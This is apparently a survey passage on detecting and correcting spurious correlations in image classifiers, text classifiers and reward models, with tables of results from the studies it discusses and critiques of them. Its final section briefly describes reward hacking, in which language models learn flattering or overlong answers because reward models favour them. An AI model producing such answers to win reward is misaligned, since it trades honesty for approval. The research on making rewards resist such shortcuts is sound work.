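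Varma and colleagues created 654 test cases in which a model had learned a known spurious correlation. On average, 61.8% of the ten regions that RaVL ranked highest contained the spurious feature, rising to 91.1% when the correlation was strong. The best alternative overall was a random ranking, at 21.2%. These tests used the true outlines of the regions, which a developer often wouldn't have.

RaVL was less successful at correcting the model's reliance on spurious features than at finding those features. In the 106 cases based on real photographs where RaVL had found the feature most reliably, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% after ordinary training, 37.7% after training with extra copies of the rare examples and 40.8% with RaVL. Accuracy on individual regions rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so the model had not become worse at recognising objects in general.

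Varma and colleagues also ran the search on existing models. One version of CLIP was 48.2 points better at recognising fast food restaurants when a shop sign with text was visible. A medical version was 15.3 points better at recognising an enlarged heart when the X-ray showed metal clips from the patient's clothing. The clips are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but a sign can be good evidence that a building is a restaurant. RaVL ranks both by their effect on accuracy, so someone still has to decide which cue to remove.

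## How are concept-level shortcuts in text found and rebalanced?

A text classifier can learn the same kind of shortcut as an image classifier. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with restaurant reviews. The training reviews that mention food are positive ones praising burgers and salsa. The classifier then labels a complaint about a Thai steak as positive, although the words "Thai steak" never appeared in training.

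Several methods for images do not carry over to text. A detector can outline a bed in a photograph, but a review can mention food anywhere and in many ways, such as "salsa", "the french dip" or "everything was overcooked", so there is no region to crop, and deleting a list of words misses the other wordings. DISC blends a faint image of a bed into a picture of a dog, but blending two sentences does not produce a third sentence. Most text datasets also record only a rating or an answer, not which topics each text mentions.

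A topic, like the context in an image, can also be legitimate evidence. Suppose 80% of reviews that mention food are positive, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the wording of a lukewarm review favours "negative" by 2 to 1. If the review mentions food, the combined odds are 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1 for "positive". The same wording in a review that doesn't mention food gives odds of 2 to 1 for "negative", assuming such reviews are evenly split. A classifier that used the topic would be right more often on lukewarm reviews like those it was trained on, but it would misclassify more of the negative ones that mention food.

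### Labelling concepts with a language model

Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to supply the missing concept labels:

1. It listed the concepts in each text, and they counted how often each one occurred.
2. From the most frequent concepts, they chose two or three per dataset that should not affect the correct answer.
3. ChatGPT then marked which of the chosen concepts each text mentions, with five worked examples in the prompt. It did this twice with some randomness in its output, and they kept only the texts and labels on which both passes agreed.

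The experiments used five datasets. Four contain reviews: 70,117 training reviews of shoes from Amazon, 34,184 of businesses from Yelp, 14,956 of films from IMDB and 7,350 of restaurants from CeBaB. The fifth, BoolQ, has 2,393 training examples, each a yes-or-no question with a passage that answers it. GPT-3.5 fees for the whole project were about $300.

CeBaB, an existing dataset for measuring the causal effects of concepts, already has human concept labels. Zhou and colleagues used those labels in their experiments and had ChatGPT annotate "service" again as a check. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among five human annotators. However, this check covers only one concept in one dataset, and "style" in a shoe review is probably harder to label than "service" in a restaurant review.

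Annotation errors usually make the measured bias smaller than the true bias. Suppose half the texts in each class mention a concept and the annotation is wrong for a random 10% of all the texts. Then 10% of the texts in each group belong in the other, and a true difference of 9 points between the groups is measured as 7.2.

### Bias@C

To measure a classifier's reliance on a concept C, Zhou and colleagues compare its accuracy on texts with and without the concept, separately for each correct label. With two labels, the measure is

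Bias@C = (accuracy with C − accuracy without C, on positive texts) − (accuracy with C − accuracy without C, on negative texts).

Suppose a classifier recognises 94% of positive reviews that mention food and 90% of those that don't, a difference of +4 points. For negative reviews the figures are 85% and 90%, a difference of −5 points. Bias@C is then 4 − (−5) = 9 points. A positive value means that the classifier leans towards "positive" when the concept is present, and a negative value means that it leans towards "negative".

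Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias, because the gain on one label offsets the loss on the other. One IMDB classifier had a Bias@C of 12.07 for "music", but on a test set with balanced labels, its accuracy differed by less than 3 points between reviews with and without music.

With five ratings, Bias@C averages the same comparison over every pair of ratings. The middle rating cancels out because it is the higher rating in two pairs and the lower one in two others. If a classifier misread three-star reviews whenever they mentioned colour, those errors would therefore not affect its Bias@C score.

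### Training on deliberately biased data

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether a stronger correlation in the training data produces a larger bias. For each concept, they made a biased training set by deleting the texts that mention the concept and have the less common label. In the biased Yelp set for "food", every review that mentions food is positive, and the reviews that don't mention it are unchanged.

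They fine-tuned two language models, or trained them further for this task, on the original and biased sets. The models were DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's 2018 model BERT, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. The table shows Bias@C in percentage points. "Label kept" is the label that all texts with the concept have in the biased set.

| Dataset and concept | Label kept | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, biased | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, biased |
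|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, size | Negative | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
| Amazon, colour | Positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Amazon, style | Positive | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| IMDB, acting | Positive | 3.70 | 8.69 | 3.51 | 4.61 |
| IMDB, comedy | Positive | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| IMDB, music | Positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Yelp, food | Positive | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
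| Yelp, service | Negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Yelp, price | Positive | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| CeBaB, food | Positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| CeBaB, service | Positive | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| CeBaB, ambiance | Positive | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| BoolQ, country | No | −1.22 | −18.90 | −9.72 | −9.67 |
| BoolQ, history | Yes | 5.21 | 50.63 | 0.82 | 2.73 |

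Bias@C moved in the expected direction for 13 of the 14 concepts with DistilBERT and 12 of the 14 with Llama 2, although some changes are tiny. The average bias size on the 12 review concepts rose from 3.5 to 8.6 points for DistilBERT but only from 3.6 to 4.8 for Llama 2. Llama 2's smaller increase may be due to its size or to the fine-tuning method, which trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

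DistilBERT's average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 74.3% on reviews that mention the concept and from 78.1% to 76.6% on the other reviews. The largest change in bias was for "history" in BoolQ, where the model could hardly answer the questions (only about 60% accuracy on the original data) and so had little besides the topic to rely on.

"Music" is the clearest exception. Deleting all the negative reviews that mention music should have strengthened the shortcut, but DistilBERT's Bias@C fell from 12.07 to 8.25. Chance may partly explain the drop, since the fine-tuning results don't include a measure of the spread between runs. If 100 negative test reviews mentioned music and the classifier got about 88% of them right, the standard error of that accuracy alone would be about 3 points. Much of the original 12 points may also have come from something other than the training data.

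### Biased examples in a prompt

A large language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight examples. In a biased prompt, the four examples that mention the concept share one label, and the four that omit it share the other. A balanced prompt has both labels in each group. The researchers repeated the test three times with different examples.

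The effect was weaker with prompting than with fine-tuning. The average magnitude of Bias@C across the 12 review concepts was 3.6 points with balanced prompts and 4.4 with biased ones. For "size", where the biased examples were negative, Bias@C moved from 0.95 to −2.64. It fell when it was expected to rise for "music" (6.40 to 5.45), "ambiance" (2.58 to 2.21) and "food" in Yelp (2.97 to 1.70). Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples are not enough to form a strong link between a concept and a label.

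The paper also reports that the bias for "service" in Yelp turned negative with biased prompts, but its table shows a small rise, from 0.39 to 0.92. In the table, the bias for "service" turned negative in CeBaB.

### A shortcut or harder texts?

Like the ratio that Singh and colleagues used for images, Bias@C compares different examples, so it can pick up differences unrelated to a shortcut. The two differences cancel if reviews that mention music are harder to classify whatever their label, but not if only the negative ones are harder. Someone who dislikes a film may still praise its soundtrack, so negative reviews that mention music may contain more praise than other negative reviews. Even a classifier that had never linked music to either label would then misclassify more of them and have a positive Bias@C.

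The results for "style" suggest something like this may be happening. Bias@C is 11.56 for DistilBERT, 16.01 for Llama 2 and 11.58 for GPT-3.5 with balanced prompts, although GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned on the shoe reviews. When Zhou and colleagues balanced DistilBERT's training data by deleting texts, the bias was still 9.79, so the imbalance in the training set explains little of it. The models may have linked style with praise before fine-tuning, which is how Zhou and colleagues interpret the bias that remains with balanced prompts. But the reviews themselves may also differ, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

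Changes in Bias@C are better evidence of a shortcut than its level, because the test reviews stay the same. The bias for "colour" rose from 1.38 to 14.99 when only the training data changed, so harder texts cannot explain the rise. Researchers would need to compare the same review with and without a mention of the concept to find out how much of the level comes from a shortcut.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, avoid much of the problem by planting the correlation themselves. Their models predict how a reviewer rated a beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth). They add a second review, about either aroma or appearance, to each palate review. In the training data, the added review is always about appearance when the palate rating is the lowest of four, and always about aroma when it is the highest. For the second and third ratings, it is about aroma one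 third and two thirds of the time, respectively. They choose the added review at random, regardless of its own rating, so only its topic helps predict the palate rating.

One test set has the same correlation as the training data, and the other reverses it. In a second experiment, the cue is the opinion about aroma. In training, each palate review comes with an aroma review of the same rating. In the reversed test set, the two ratings differ. The table shows macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and gives every rating equal weight.

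| Model | Topic, same | Topic, reversed | Opinion, same | Opinion, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.786 | 0.658 | 0.905 | 0.694 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.797 | 0.772 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.441 |
| A2R | 0.663 | 0.474 | 0.775 | 0.610 |
| CR | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.781 | 0.570 |
| AFR | 0.765 | 0.612 | 0.889 | 0.667 |

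BERT loses 0.128 when the topics are reversed, so it clearly learned the topic as a shortcut. The Llama models lose at most 0.020, which fits the small changes Llama 2 showed on the biased datasets. But Llama 3 loses 0.226 when the opinions are reversed, slightly more than BERT, so misleading praise evidently affects it even though a misleading topic barely does.

The last three rows show methods designed to resist spurious correlations. A2R and CR are meant to select the parts of a text that justify the label, and AFR retrains the last layer of BERT with more weight on under-represented examples. CR's score drops half as much as BERT's on the topic test, but it is lower than BERT's in all four columns. The scores of A2R and AFR drop more than BERT's when the topics are reversed.

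### Adding the concept to other texts

To reduce the bias, Zhou and colleagues balance the labels among the texts that mention a concept. The simplest way is downsampling, which deletes texts with the more common label, but this can discard much of the data. Their own method adds counterfactual examples instead. If too few negative reviews mention food, they have ChatGPT add a mention of food to other negative reviews while keeping the sentiment. In one example, ChatGPT adds a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a disappointed review of a zoo.

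They compared both methods with masking, which hides the ten words most associated with the concept. The measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(t, c) = log [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))].

Here p(t) is the share of texts with word t, p(c) is the share with concept c, and p(t, c) is the share with both. The table shows DistilBERT's Bias@C for the eight review concepts that started above 1.

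| Concept | Original | Downsampling | Counterfactuals | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.11 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 1.88 |
| Colour | 1.38 | 2.54 | 2.06 | 5.94 |
| Style | 11.56 | 9.79 | 9.16 | 10.29 |
| Acting | 3.70 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 4.75 |
| Comedy | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 | 1.08 |
| Music | 12.07 | 7.71 | 4.05 | 8.28 |
| Food (Yelp) | 3.42 | −0.88 | 2.86 | 2.02 |
| Service (Yelp) | 2.44 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 1.02 |
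| Mean absolute value | 4.90 | 3.43 | 2.74 | 4.41 |

(Zhou and colleagues give 3.43 for downsampling, although the values in that column average 3.39.)

Counterfactuals reduce the average bias most, and they raise average accuracy on texts with the concept from 79.2% to 80.4%. But nearly half of the reduction comes from "music". Without it, the average bias would be almost the same with counterfactuals (2.6) as with downsampling (2.8). All three methods made the bias for "colour" worse. Choosing only concepts whose bias started above 1 also makes every method look slightly better, because some of those values were probably high by chance and would have fallen in a second run anyway.

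The methods rank differently on Llama 2. The average bias across ten concepts was 4.2 with the original data, 3.9 with downsampling, 2.9 with counterfactuals and 3.0 with masking. Counterfactuals raised the bias for "music" from 5.35 to 8.01, while masking lowered it to 2.68. The results on BoolQ were mixed for both models.

Zhou and colleagues take the weak effect of masking on DistilBERT as evidence that the shortcut involves more than a few words. They also found that the model's internal vectors for words about the same concept, such as "taupe" and "maroon", tend to cluster, which would help a shortcut spread from one wording to another. However, the masking test is lenient because PMI ignores how common a word is. A word that appears in only two reviews, both about size, can outrank one that appears in thousands. The ten masked words for "size" include "9m", "8w" and "sizing" but not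 "size". The test shows that masking these ten words is not enough, but masking more words might work better.

### Can generated sentences become a new cue?

Most of the counterfactual examples that ChatGPT writes for a concept have the label that was too rare for that concept. If ChatGPT's sentences have a recognisable style, a classifier could learn that food described in that style means "negative" and still treat other mentions of food as positive. The grey boxes in SPIRE's edited images pose the same risk.

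Language models can learn style as a shortcut. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* used Llama 2 70B to rewrite Yelp reviews in a formal or casual style and linked the style to the rating. Reversing the link lowered BERT's macro F1 by 0.215 and Llama 3's by 0.251. With imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway instead, BERT's fell by 0.334. These styles are far more distinct than one added sentence is likely to be, so the experiment shows that the risk exists but not how large it is for counterfactuals.

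The correction must have worked at least partly despite the new cue, because Bias@C fell on test reviews that contain no inserted sentences. The cue may still have weakened it. A useful control, which Zhou and colleagues did not run, would be to have ChatGPT insert mentions of food into positive reviews as well, or an unrelated sentence into other reviews, so that its style appears with both labels. In the zoo example, "limited choices" is also itself a complaint, so a classifier could learn from the complaint and ignore the mention of food.

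### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Counting frequent topics finds "food" and "service", but it would miss a rare concept that is closely tied to a label. An earlier paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), looks for suspicious words directly by examining how training changes which words lie near each other in a model's representation. Its list of spurious words, which human annotators checked, includes "Canada" and "monkeys" for one dataset and "liberal" and "flashy" for another. Someone must still work out which concept, if any, connects the listed words.

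More recent tools use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes a vector x that represents a piece of text and rewrites it as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero. A common version is

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

TopK keeps only the K largest values, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them each come to represent one recognisable concept, such as protests or cats in a collection of news headlines.

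Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use these features to find concepts that predict a label. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an SAE on text vectors, selects the most predictive features and has a language model describe each one. The selection can use LASSO, a regression that penalises the size of its weights w:

minimise Σ (y − w · z)² + λ Σ |w_i|.

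The first sum runs over the texts, each with label y, and the second runs over the features. A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero weights become candidates. The language model then compares texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't activate it, and might describe the difference as "mentions being surprised". *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than the alternatives on synthetic datasets with known answers.

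LASSO often keeps only one of several features that carry the same information, so a concept missing from the list may still be a shortcut. The list also mixes shortcuts with features that define the label, and a person has to separate them. For restaurant reviews, this means separating "praises the meal", which should come near the top, from the shortcut "mentions a meal".

A concept can also predict opposite outcomes in different parts of the data. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues looked for features that predict which of two responses people prefer. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while the annotators of two other datasets disliked them. Pooling such datasets could cancel the two effects, so the feature might never be selected. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this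 by letting researchers name known variables, such as the source of a text, and selecting features conditional on them.

Finding a shortcut can lead directly to a change in the data. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site for comparing chatbot responses, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

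### Looking for unexpected pairs

HypotheSAEs needs a label to predict. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, search for pairs of concepts that occur together, whether or not either is a label. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE that has 65,536 features, and record which features are active anywhere in the text. They score each pair by normalised PMI:

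NPMI(i, j) = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)).

The score is 1 when two features always occur together and 0 when they are independent. If 10 of 1,000 comments are in Croatian, and all 10 are among the 20 comments full of emojis, the score is log 50 / log 100, or 0.85.

Most high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose descriptions have dissimilar meanings. In one test, they planted ten generated texts with unusual combinations, such as baseball rules explained in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found them in only some orderings of the texts.

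On a set of internet comments, the method linked offensive language with race, gender and religion. A toxicity classifier trained on such comments could learn to treat a mention of religion as a sign of toxicity.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a model had learned a correlation found in its training data. In 10,000 examples used to train Tulu 3, a chat model based on Llama 3.1, mathematical prompts with lists were correlated with the idea of hope in the responses. This was because the dataset's makers had asked for the phrase "I hope it is correct" when they generated the examples. The researchers then wrote new prompts with different combinations of features. Tulu 3 used the phrase especially when a problem had several parts and a named character, even in some coding questions, while the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 never used it. This test provides much stronger evidence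 of a learned shortcut than the correlation in the data alone.

The search still leaves a lot of manual work. With 65,536 features there are more than 2 billion pairs, and someone has to read examples to decide which of the pairs left after filtering matter. Keeping only pairs with dissimilar descriptions could also discard a harmful shortcut because it looks natural.

### Starting from the classifier's errors

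Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool that starts from the classifier's behaviour instead of from correlations in the data. It trains an SAE on the classifier's own activations and ranks the features by the predictions and errors that accompany them. For a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, a user can rank features by

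(texts with the feature that are about science or technology but predicted as business) / (all texts with the feature).

A feature near the top of this ranking may explain that error. But a feature active in only four texts scores 50% if the classifier makes the error on two of them, so the user also needs to check how many texts the feature is active in. The feature may also simply mark difficult texts, the same ambiguity that affects Bias@C.

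Five PhD students who tried SAEfarer found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles instead of short excerpts. For some high-error features, they could not tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had the wrong label. Some students doubted the quality of the SAEs because some features had no clear meaning or did not respond to new test sentences as expected.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that such unreliability matters less for discovering concepts than for other uses. SAEs have done worse than simple methods at detecting concepts that have already been named. Across 113 classification tasks, for instance, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built on the language model's original activations. SAEs are more useful for proposing concepts that nobody thought to name. Once a concept has a name, a language model can annotate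 the texts for it directly, as ChatGPT did for "food" and "service", and the SAE is no longer needed. A developer can then calculate Bias@C for the new concept and, if the concept should not affect the label, rebalance the training data.

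## How can a concept's effect on a text prediction be estimated and limited in training?

Bias@C compares a classifier's accuracy on different reviews. A concept's effect is how much a prediction would change if only that concept were altered in the same review, and the two values can differ greatly.

Suppose a classifier predicts restaurant ratings. Praise for the food instead of criticism raises its prediction by 2 stars, and praise for the service instead of criticism raises it by 1 star. Good restaurants tend to do both well, so 90% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, while only 20% of those that criticise the service do. If the other reviews all criticise the food, the average predictions for good and bad service differ by

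1 + 2 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 2.4 stars.

Only 1 of these 2.4 stars comes from the service. The food is a confounder, meaning it varies with the service and also affects the prediction.

### Editing one aspect of a review

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measured concepts' effects by having crowdworkers edit 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable. They asked the workers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and keep everything else the same. In a simplified example, an edit changes a rude waiter to a friendly one but leaves the lobster dinner as it was. An edit could also remove the aspect from the review.

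This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five crowdworkers then judged each aspect of every text and rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority judgement of the edited aspect matched the editor's goal.

If f is the classifier, the effect of changing a concept from c to c′ in one review is

effect = f(review with c′) − f(review with c).

Averaging over many pairs gives the concept's average effect on the classifier. The same calculation with the crowdworkers' star ratings gives its effect on human judgement. The table compares the two effects, in stars, for BERT fine-tuned on the reviews.

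| Aspect | Negative to positive: people | Negative to positive: BERT | Positive to not mentioned: people | Positive to not mentioned: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. That seems right for food, but changing the service from negative to positive moves BERT's prediction 45% more than it moves the human rating. A classifier that treated good service as a sign of good food would show this pattern. However, the human averages are rough. Changing service from negative to unmentioned adds 0.91 stars and from unmentioned to positive adds 0.53, a total of 1.44, but changing it directly from negative to positive adds only 0.98. The three averages come from different sets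 of reviews, and that alone shifts them by as much as the gap between BERT and the crowdworkers.

All four aspects should also have some effect on the rating. A classifier that ignored the service entirely would be wrong too, so the sensible goal is to give each aspect the right amount of influence.

Human edits are expensive, and Abraham and colleagues used theirs mainly to check methods that estimate effects without them. Their baseline finds another real review with the aspect labels that the edited review would have, and takes the difference between the classifier's predictions for the original review and the matched one. This baseline best captured both the direction and the size of the effects. Only two of the more elaborate methods equalled it on any measure, and the CAV-based method was not one of them. The comparison somewhat favoured the baseline, which is given information about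 which change it has to predict and uses predicted labels for all four aspects, while the CAV method has neither.

### Counterfactuals written by a model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, point out that CEBaB covers short texts with only four concepts, and that a person's edit is a guess at what the reviewer would have written. They avoid the guess by generating the original texts too:

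1. They draw a causal graph of the concepts. A formula sets each concept's value from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise.
2. A language model writes a text from these values, using a real text as a template and a description of the supposed writer.
3. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept and recompute every concept that depends on it. The noise, the template and the writer stay the same, and the language model writes the text again with no randomness in its output.

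The three resulting datasets cover disease detection, the screening of CVs and the prediction of workplace violence.

Unlike CEBaB's pairs, these pairs also capture the effect a concept has through other concepts. If a candidate's education influences their work experience in the graph, changing the education also changes the experience, and the measured effect includes both. An editor following CEBaB's instructions would change only the education. CEBaB's narrower measure is usually the relevant one for a shortcut, since a developer wants to know whether the classifier responds to the cue itself.

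Matching did best again, this time using the representations of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, but Toker and colleagues still see substantial room for improvement. They found that fine-tuned models followed the effects built into the data, while GPT-4o and some other commercial models barely responded to demographic concepts. They suggest the companies' training against bias may be the reason. The counterfactuals are exact only for this artificial world, so a method that does well on them could still fail on real CVs.

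### Turning an estimated effect into a training target

Effect estimates can help decide which correlations a classifier should keep. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of "Spielberg", a word that is common in positive film reviews but expresses no praise. They trained a second classifier, with effect estimates as input, to separate such words from words that do express sentiment. They then used its output to choose which words the sentiment classifier receives.

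Many cues are partly spurious and partly genuine. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, discuss film reviews that contain a score such as "8/10". The score can mislead a classifier when the text is clearly negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They therefore want the score to affect the classifier's prediction exactly as much as it affects the true label.

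Their method, FEAG, first estimates that response. Let T be 1 if a text Z contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, let X be the rest of the text, and let Y be the label. The obvious approach is to train a model g, switch the feature on and off in each text and average the difference. But g may already have learned the spurious correlation, so the estimate needs a correction:

estimate = mean[g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + mean[α(Z) × (Y − g(Z))].

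The second term adds up the model's errors, with larger weights α on texts that break the correlation. The usual weight for a text with the feature is 1/p, where p is the probability that a text like it would contain the feature. If a cheerful comment contains the word "kill" and the probability of that was 1%, its weight is 100, so a handful of such comments can dominate the estimate. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to produce the weights directly. They call this the Riesz estimator.

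The estimators were tested on online comments with an artificial feature whose true effect on the "toxic" label was 50 percentage points. With BERT and 5% of the comments breaking the correlation, the average error was 17.4 points without correction, 31.4 with the usual weights and 1.5 with the Riesz estimator. With DistilBERT and only 1% of the comments breaking the correlation, even the Riesz estimate was off by 15.6 points.

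The estimates τ_j for m features then enter the loss:

L + λ (1/m) Σ_j [f(X_j, 1) − f(X_j, 0) − τ_j]².

L is the ordinary loss and f is the classifier's prediction. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.8 probability of being positive with the score and 0.2 without it. With a target of zero, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36, and training pushes the classifier to ignore the score. With a target of 0.3, the penalty is 0.09, and it falls to zero when the score changes the probability by 0.3. If training applies this penalty to each review separately, it pushes for the same change in clear and ambiguous reviews, although in the "8/10" example the change should differ somewhat between them.

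In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma used a version that adds training texts instead. It switches the feature in copies of the texts and changes some of the copies' labels to match the estimated effect. For example, if 60% of the reviews without a score are negative and the effect of a high score is 0.3, the method adds a high score to copies of these reviews and changes half of the negative labels to positive, which raises the share of positive labels from 40% to 70%.

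### Zero or the estimated effect?

The table gives BERT's results in per cent. "Total" is accuracy on all test texts, and "groups" is the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and feature. The feature is the artificial one in the first dataset, the word "kill" in the second, and a score of 7, 8 or 9 in the film reviews.

| Method | Artificial, total | Artificial, groups | "Kill", total | "Kill", groups | Films, total | Films, groups |
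|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8 | 51.0 | 79.4 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| Feature deleted from texts | 82.8 | 61.2 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 76.8 |
| GroupDRO | 66.0 | 59.7 | 73.2 | 67.1 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| FEAG, target of zero | 87.0 | 52.0 | 78.9 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| FEAG, Riesz estimate | 87.6 | 52.4 | 79.7 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| FEAG, usual weights | 87.9 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 88.8 | 71.2 |

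Bansal and Sharma argue that using the estimated effect as the target is the best compromise because it improves the group average without lowering total accuracy much. On the two sets of comments, it beats a target of zero on both measures, but by less than a point. On the film reviews, a target of zero gives a group average 4.6 points higher and nearly the same total accuracy.

Total accuracy also overstates how well a classifier works here, because the test texts contain the same correlation as the training texts. In the film dataset, the score alone predicts the sentiment about 90% of the time, so a classifier with 89% accuracy may use little of the review besides the score. On negative reviews with a high score, accuracy was 5.8% with ordinary training, 15.3% with the estimated target and 33.3% with the zero target. Deleting the scores from the texts raised it to 79.4%.

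The last row of the table shows the results of training with a poor estimate. For "kill", the usual weights gave an effect of 36 points, more than twice the Riesz estimate of 16. Training towards the larger figure reduced accuracy on harmless comments that contain the word from 5.8% to zero. On the artificial dataset, the classifier was wrong on every comment that broke the correlation. On the film reviews, the usual weights happened to give a lower estimate than Riesz, 45 points against 53, and accuracy on negative reviews with a high score rose to 39.2%. Training towards an overestimate therefore teaches the shortcut, while an underestimate acts like partial removal, so a developer who cares most about the rare cases would do better to err towards a low estimate.

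*Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) likewise pulls a classifier towards each attribute's estimated effect, but reports theoretical and experimental evidence that the method tolerates errors in the estimates.

Even an accurate estimate can be a bad target if the labels reflect prejudice. When Bansal and Sharma estimated how much single words affect the toxicity labels in their dataset of comments, they got 14.6 points for "racist" and almost zero for "guys", as expected. But they also got 22.3 points for "gay" and 12.9 for "black", probably because of the annotators' biases. Training towards these figures would reproduce the prejudice, so zero is a better target for such words.

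FEAG also has to create a version of the text with the feature switched, which is easy when the feature is a word or a score. For a feature like "mentions food", someone would have to rewrite the review, and mistakes in the rewrite would introduce errors into the estimate.

### Rewards that don't depend on the concept

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model learns to give such answers higher scores, and the language model learns to produce them.

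Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want the reward to stay the same when only an irrelevant factor Z changes. Checking this directly would require counterfactual pairs, which they consider too hard to obtain. They enforce a weaker condition, that rewards have the same distribution whatever the value of Z. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x and y⁻ the other one, the loss is

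−E log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

The first part of the training objective is the usual loss for a reward model r. For the second part, examples are sorted into bins by Z, such as texts with and without a concept, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the rewards in two bins are.

The concept can still affect the reward when the distributions are equal. Suppose a reward model adds a point for mentioning food, but the answers that mention food score a point lower in other respects. The distributions match and the penalty is zero, although the model still rewards mentioning food. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal distributions are a necessary but not sufficient condition. They also tested a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with preferred answers and rejected ones only with rejected ones.

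To test concepts, they used the Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews with the concept labels from Zhou and colleagues, and filtered the reviews to strengthen the link between a concept and positive sentiment. The preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the reviews, then trained it further with each reward model. The table shows their results averaged over the three concepts in each dataset. Bias is the average size of Bias@C in percentage points, and accuracy is the percentage of reviews mentioning the concept that the model labelled correctly.

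| Dataset | Bias, ordinary | Bias, unconditional | Bias, conditional | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, unconditional | Accuracy, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| Amazon | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |

Both versions reduce the bias for all nine concepts. On IMDB, however, the conditional version is only 57.6% accurate on a task with two possible answers. Its low bias score there is not very impressive, because a model that guessed at random would have no bias.

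On Yelp, accuracy rises by about 28 points, far more than removing a 14-point bias should achieve, which suggests that training with the ordinary reward model went badly for some other reason. Wang and colleagues describe filtering Yelp so that all positive reviews were linked to food, yet the ordinary model's Bias@C was only 7.3 for "food", against 18.9 for "price" and −15.5 for "service". The comparison also omits the model before reward training, so it is hard to tell how much of the bias came from the rewards.

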